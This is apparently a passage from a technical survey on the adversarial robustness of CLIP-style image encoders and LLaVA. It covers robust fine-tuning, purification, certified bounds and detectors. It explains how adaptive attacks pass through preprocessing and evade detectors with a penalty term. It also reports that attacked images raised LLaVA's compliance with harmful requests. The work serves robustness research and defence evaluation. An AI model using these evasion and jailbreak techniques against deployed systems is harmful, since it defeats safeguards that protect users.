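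Of the three, FARE kept its vectors closest to their original values but lost the most predictions. Much of the remaining distance came from retraining, since FARE's vectors for unaltered pictures had already moved by 0.161. A small movement can change the label, while a large one may not if it is in directions that no caption depends on.

In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to combine the strengths of TeCoA and FARE. They argue that encoders trained with text do better on familiar class names, while those trained to keep their vectors stable do better on new collections. They train one encoder of each kind and make each match some of the other's outputs on unaltered pictures, which keeps the two from diverging. The final encoder is a running average of their weights, and they report that it does better than either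 kind trained alone. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) keeps the text but replaces TeCoA's fixed caption template with richer descriptions, so that the attacks used in training depend less on exact wording.

### Vision-language models with a retrained encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with different image encoders. They attacked the whole model with 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD, trying to make it output each of six chosen sentences on 25 pictures. Every attempt succeeded at 2/255 with the original CLIP encoder, but none succeeded at 2/255 or 4/255 with the FARE or TeCoA encoders trained at 4/255. They warn that the attack was much less successful with only 500 steps, so a shorter test could have made a vulnerable model look safe.

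Making captions worse was easier than forcing the model to output a chosen sentence. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, the caption score on COCO photographs fell from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE and from 88.3 to 35.3 with TeCoA. Adversarial images made against LLaVA with the original CLIP did no damage when FARE replaced it, but this doesn't protect against an attacker who downloads the public FARE weights.

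*PA-Attack* tested encoder-only attacks on LLaVA with retrained encoders. The table shows the scores that remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Task | TeCoA, after VEAttack | TeCoA, after *PA-Attack* | FARE, after VEAttack | FARE, after *PA-Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 43.9 | 25.8 | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.2 | 15.1 | 34.1 | 30.7 |
| Questions about text in images | 16.5 | 10.6 | 22.2 | 14.1 |

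Both defences helped, since the same attacks had made captions almost useless with the original CLIP. FARE still lost more than half of its ordinary score on COCO. One possible reason is that its training loss compares one vector per picture, while LLaVA receives one per patch, so training protects the patch vectors only indirectly.

*PA-Attack* takes the results as a sign that its perturbations are harder to defend against than those of simpler attacks, but its advantage over VEAttack on FARE's captions is only about three and a half points. The paper does not state ε for this test, which makes the TeCoA result hard to interpret. The COCO score of 25.8 is lower than any that Schlarmann and colleagues obtained for TeCoA by attacking the whole of LLaVA, even at 4/255. If *PA-Attack* stayed within that budget, the earlier tests overstated TeCoA's robustness.

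Results for FARE also vary widely between tests. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA at 2/255, its COCO score fell to 53.6 with a FARE encoder trained at that budget. In a later test by Cui and colleagues, also at 2/255, the score fell only to 70.1 under the stronger of two attacks. The encoders may not have been identical, but a weaker attack in the later test probably accounts for part of the difference. TRAG beat FARE by 3.4 points in the later test, much less than the 16.5-point gap between the two FARE results.

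### Why a match becomes visible

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compares the same targeted attack on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The networks were ResNet-50 image classifiers, and the representation was the layer before the class scores. The attack used PGD to change a source picture so that its representation moved toward that of a target picture. With no limit on the perturbation, the picture produced by attacking the ordinary network often still looked like the source, while the one from the adversarially trained network looked like the target.

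A further test limited the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. On the ordinary network, PGD got close to the target representation without moving far from the source picture. On the robust network, it got close only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Even under tight limits, when the match was poor, recognisable features of the target began to appear in the picture.

Under an ℓ2 limit of $\epsilon$, an attack can move the representation about $\epsilon\|J^{\top}u\|_2$ along a unit direction $u$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian. Adversarial training penalises strong responses to small perturbations, so it tends to shrink $\|J^{\top}u\|_2$. If this norm shrinks by a factor of ten, the attacker needs an $\epsilon$ about ten times larger to move the representation equally far. The network must still respond to differences between real objects to classify them, so the changes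 that remain effective tend to be ones a person would also notice.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a robust network may give two pictures similar representations only if the pictures look similar. Their evidence that such pictures look alike is mostly a set of examples, but Yang and Zhou's later experiments with adversarially trained versions of CLIP also suggest that they do.

A robust encoder may stop an imperceptible attack from matching the target representation but still allow a shift large enough to make a task fail. LeWorldModel's planner failed when an attack displaced its goal by about 9 pixels, even though the representation did not come close to the target.

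### Processing the input

Blurring or compressing a picture can remove fine perturbations before the encoder receives them. Purification goes further by using an image generator to redraw the picture, often by adding random noise and then removing it along with the perturbation. If $P$ is the processing, the system computes $E(P(x))$. A perturbation made for $E$ alone may fail, but an attacker who knows about $P$ can attack the combination. By the chain rule, the gradient is

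$$2J_P^{\top}J_E^{\top}\big(E(P(x+\delta))-z^{*}\big),$$

where $J_P$ and $J_E$ are the Jacobians of the two stages.

Suppose raising one pixel by a small amount $t$ moves the representation $3t$ toward the target, while raising its neighbour by $t$ moves it $t$ away. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the first, lowers the second and moves the representation 4ε toward the target. If a blur replaces both pixels with their average, those changes cancel and the representation doesn't move. But if the attacker computes the gradient through the blur, they raise both pixels and move the representation 2ε. A test that used only the perturbation computed without the blur would suggest that the blur stops the attack, when it only halves the distance the attack can move the representation.

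Testing JPEG compression and purification calls for two remedies from Athalye and colleagues. The attacker replaces JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation in the backward pass and averages gradients over many draws of purification's random noise. Averaging can require a lot of computation. If purification takes 100 network passes and the attacker averages 20 draws at each of 100 PGD steps, one image needs 200,000 forward passes and about as many backward passes. A researcher with limited computing power may therefore run too weak an attack and wrongly conclude that the defence is robust.

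Some defences add their own perturbation to the image. *FPT-Noise* (2025) proposes a counterattack of this kind for CLIP that runs when the system receives an image and requires no retraining. It builds on an earlier observation that small random noise changes the representations of attacked images less than those of ordinary ones. The usual attack losses have no term for reducing this difference. An attacker who knew about the defence could add one that makes the attacked image respond to noise as an ordinary image does, so a convincing test has to include such an attack.

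### Proven limits on movement

A proof covers every permitted perturbation, including those that PGD fails to find. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that

$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2\le L\|\delta\|_2$$

for every picture and perturbation. If the target is at distance $D$, no perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can close more than a fraction $L\epsilon/D$ of that distance.

For the two-pixel encoder from earlier, $L$ is 2.30, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.141, so the representation can move by at most 0.33. The more distant target was 0.67 away, so every attack must leave a distance of at least 0.34. The best attack left 0.42, so the bound holds but is slightly loose.

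Bounds for deep networks are usually much looser. Multiplying the maximum stretch of each layer gives a valid $L$, but for 12 layers that can each double a distance, that $L$ is 4,096, and a single perturbation is unlikely to get the maximum stretch from every layer. Developers can design or train a network to have a small $L$, but this also limits how sharply it can distinguish similar pictures.

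Randomised smoothing gets a limit without examining the layers. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture and combines the results. As Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, note, averaging the outputs gives a bounded Lipschitz constant if the outputs themselves are bounded. For an encoder whose vectors have length 1, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average vector moves by at most

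$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\approx0.80\,\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.25 and a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.1, the limit on the representation's movement is 0.32. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224-by-224 image permits a perturbation of ℓ2 size about 12. Keeping the movement below 0.5 at that size would require a σ of about 19 times the full brightness range, and that much noise would completely obscure the picture.

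Kumar and Goldstein extended smoothing to outputs that are not bounded vectors, such as sets and images. Their method returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, so a few extreme outputs cannot move the result far. Suppose that, for every permitted perturbation, a ball of radius $R$ around the original result still contains more than half of the noisy outputs. The smallest ball for the perturbed picture contains at least half of the same outputs, so the two balls share a point. Its radius is at most $R$, so the two centres are at most $2R$ apart.

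The calculation of $R$ uses the fact that a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε can lower the share of noisy outputs in a ball by at most a known amount. Before allowing for sampling error, the ball must hold 84% of the original outputs if ε = σ, and 98% if ε = 2σ. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be too slow, so the method approximates it, which raises the limit from $2R$ to $3R$. For cosine distance, which satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, the limit would be $10R$.

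The method was tested on a face detector with ℓ2 perturbations from 0.1 to 0.5. With ε = 2σ, the median certified overlap between the boxes drawn for the original and perturbed pictures stayed above 80% across 50 photographs. The certificate holds with 99% probability and requires about 20,000 runs of the detector per photograph. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 is small for an image. Spread evenly over 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by only a third of a brightness level, so the certificate doesn't cover an attack that changes every value by even one level.

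### Detectors and attacks that know about them

A detector gives each input a score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. In the easiest test, researchers make attacked images without considering the detector and count how many it flags. An attacker who knows the detector can instead minimise

$$\|E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\ s(x+\delta)-t\big),$$

where λ sets how much weight avoiding an alarm gets. PGD works as before if the attacker can compute or approximate the gradient of $s$.

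If a targeted attack matches the target picture's representation exactly, a detector that examines only the representation will flag the attacked picture only if it would also flag the target. A detector that examines the pixels or uses another encoder is harder to evade, because the attacker must both match the target and avoid detection within the same perturbation budget. The useful measure for such a detector is how close the attack gets to the target's representation without raising an alarm.

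Detectors have a poor record against attacks designed for them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they tested by changing the attack's loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences of various kinds, although the developers had generally tried to test them against informed attackers. They argue that each defence needs its own attack, because a standard one may target the wrong part of the defence. The choice of attack matters even when nobody optimises against the detector. LeWorldModel's surprise score, for example, missed many of the attacks that displaced the block consistently.

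Testing a defence against fixed attacks is informative when the attacker can no longer respond, as with cloaked photographs already online, but much less so when the attacker can submit new images to a running system.

When PGD fails against a defence, it shows only that one search, with one loss and a limited number of steps, found no damaging image. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation. A stronger attack can reduce this bound, and only a proof can give a lower bound. The failure is more informative if the same search succeeds on the undefended encoder, the gradient includes every stage of the defence, and many more steps and restarts change nothing. The attack's success rate should also increase with ε. It did for FARE trained at ε = 2/255, whose average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 20.5% when Schlarmann and colleagues raised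 the attack's ε from 2/255 to 4/255.

Even a thorough attack tests a defence only against perturbations in the attack's projection set. In another test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA complied with harmful requests more often when given attacked images. With FARE trained at 4/255, it complied with 13 of 40 requests before the attack, 15 at a budget of 16/255 and 23 at 64/255. With the original CLIP, the figures were 12, 24 and 36. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that the test is preliminary and may overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind are still improving.
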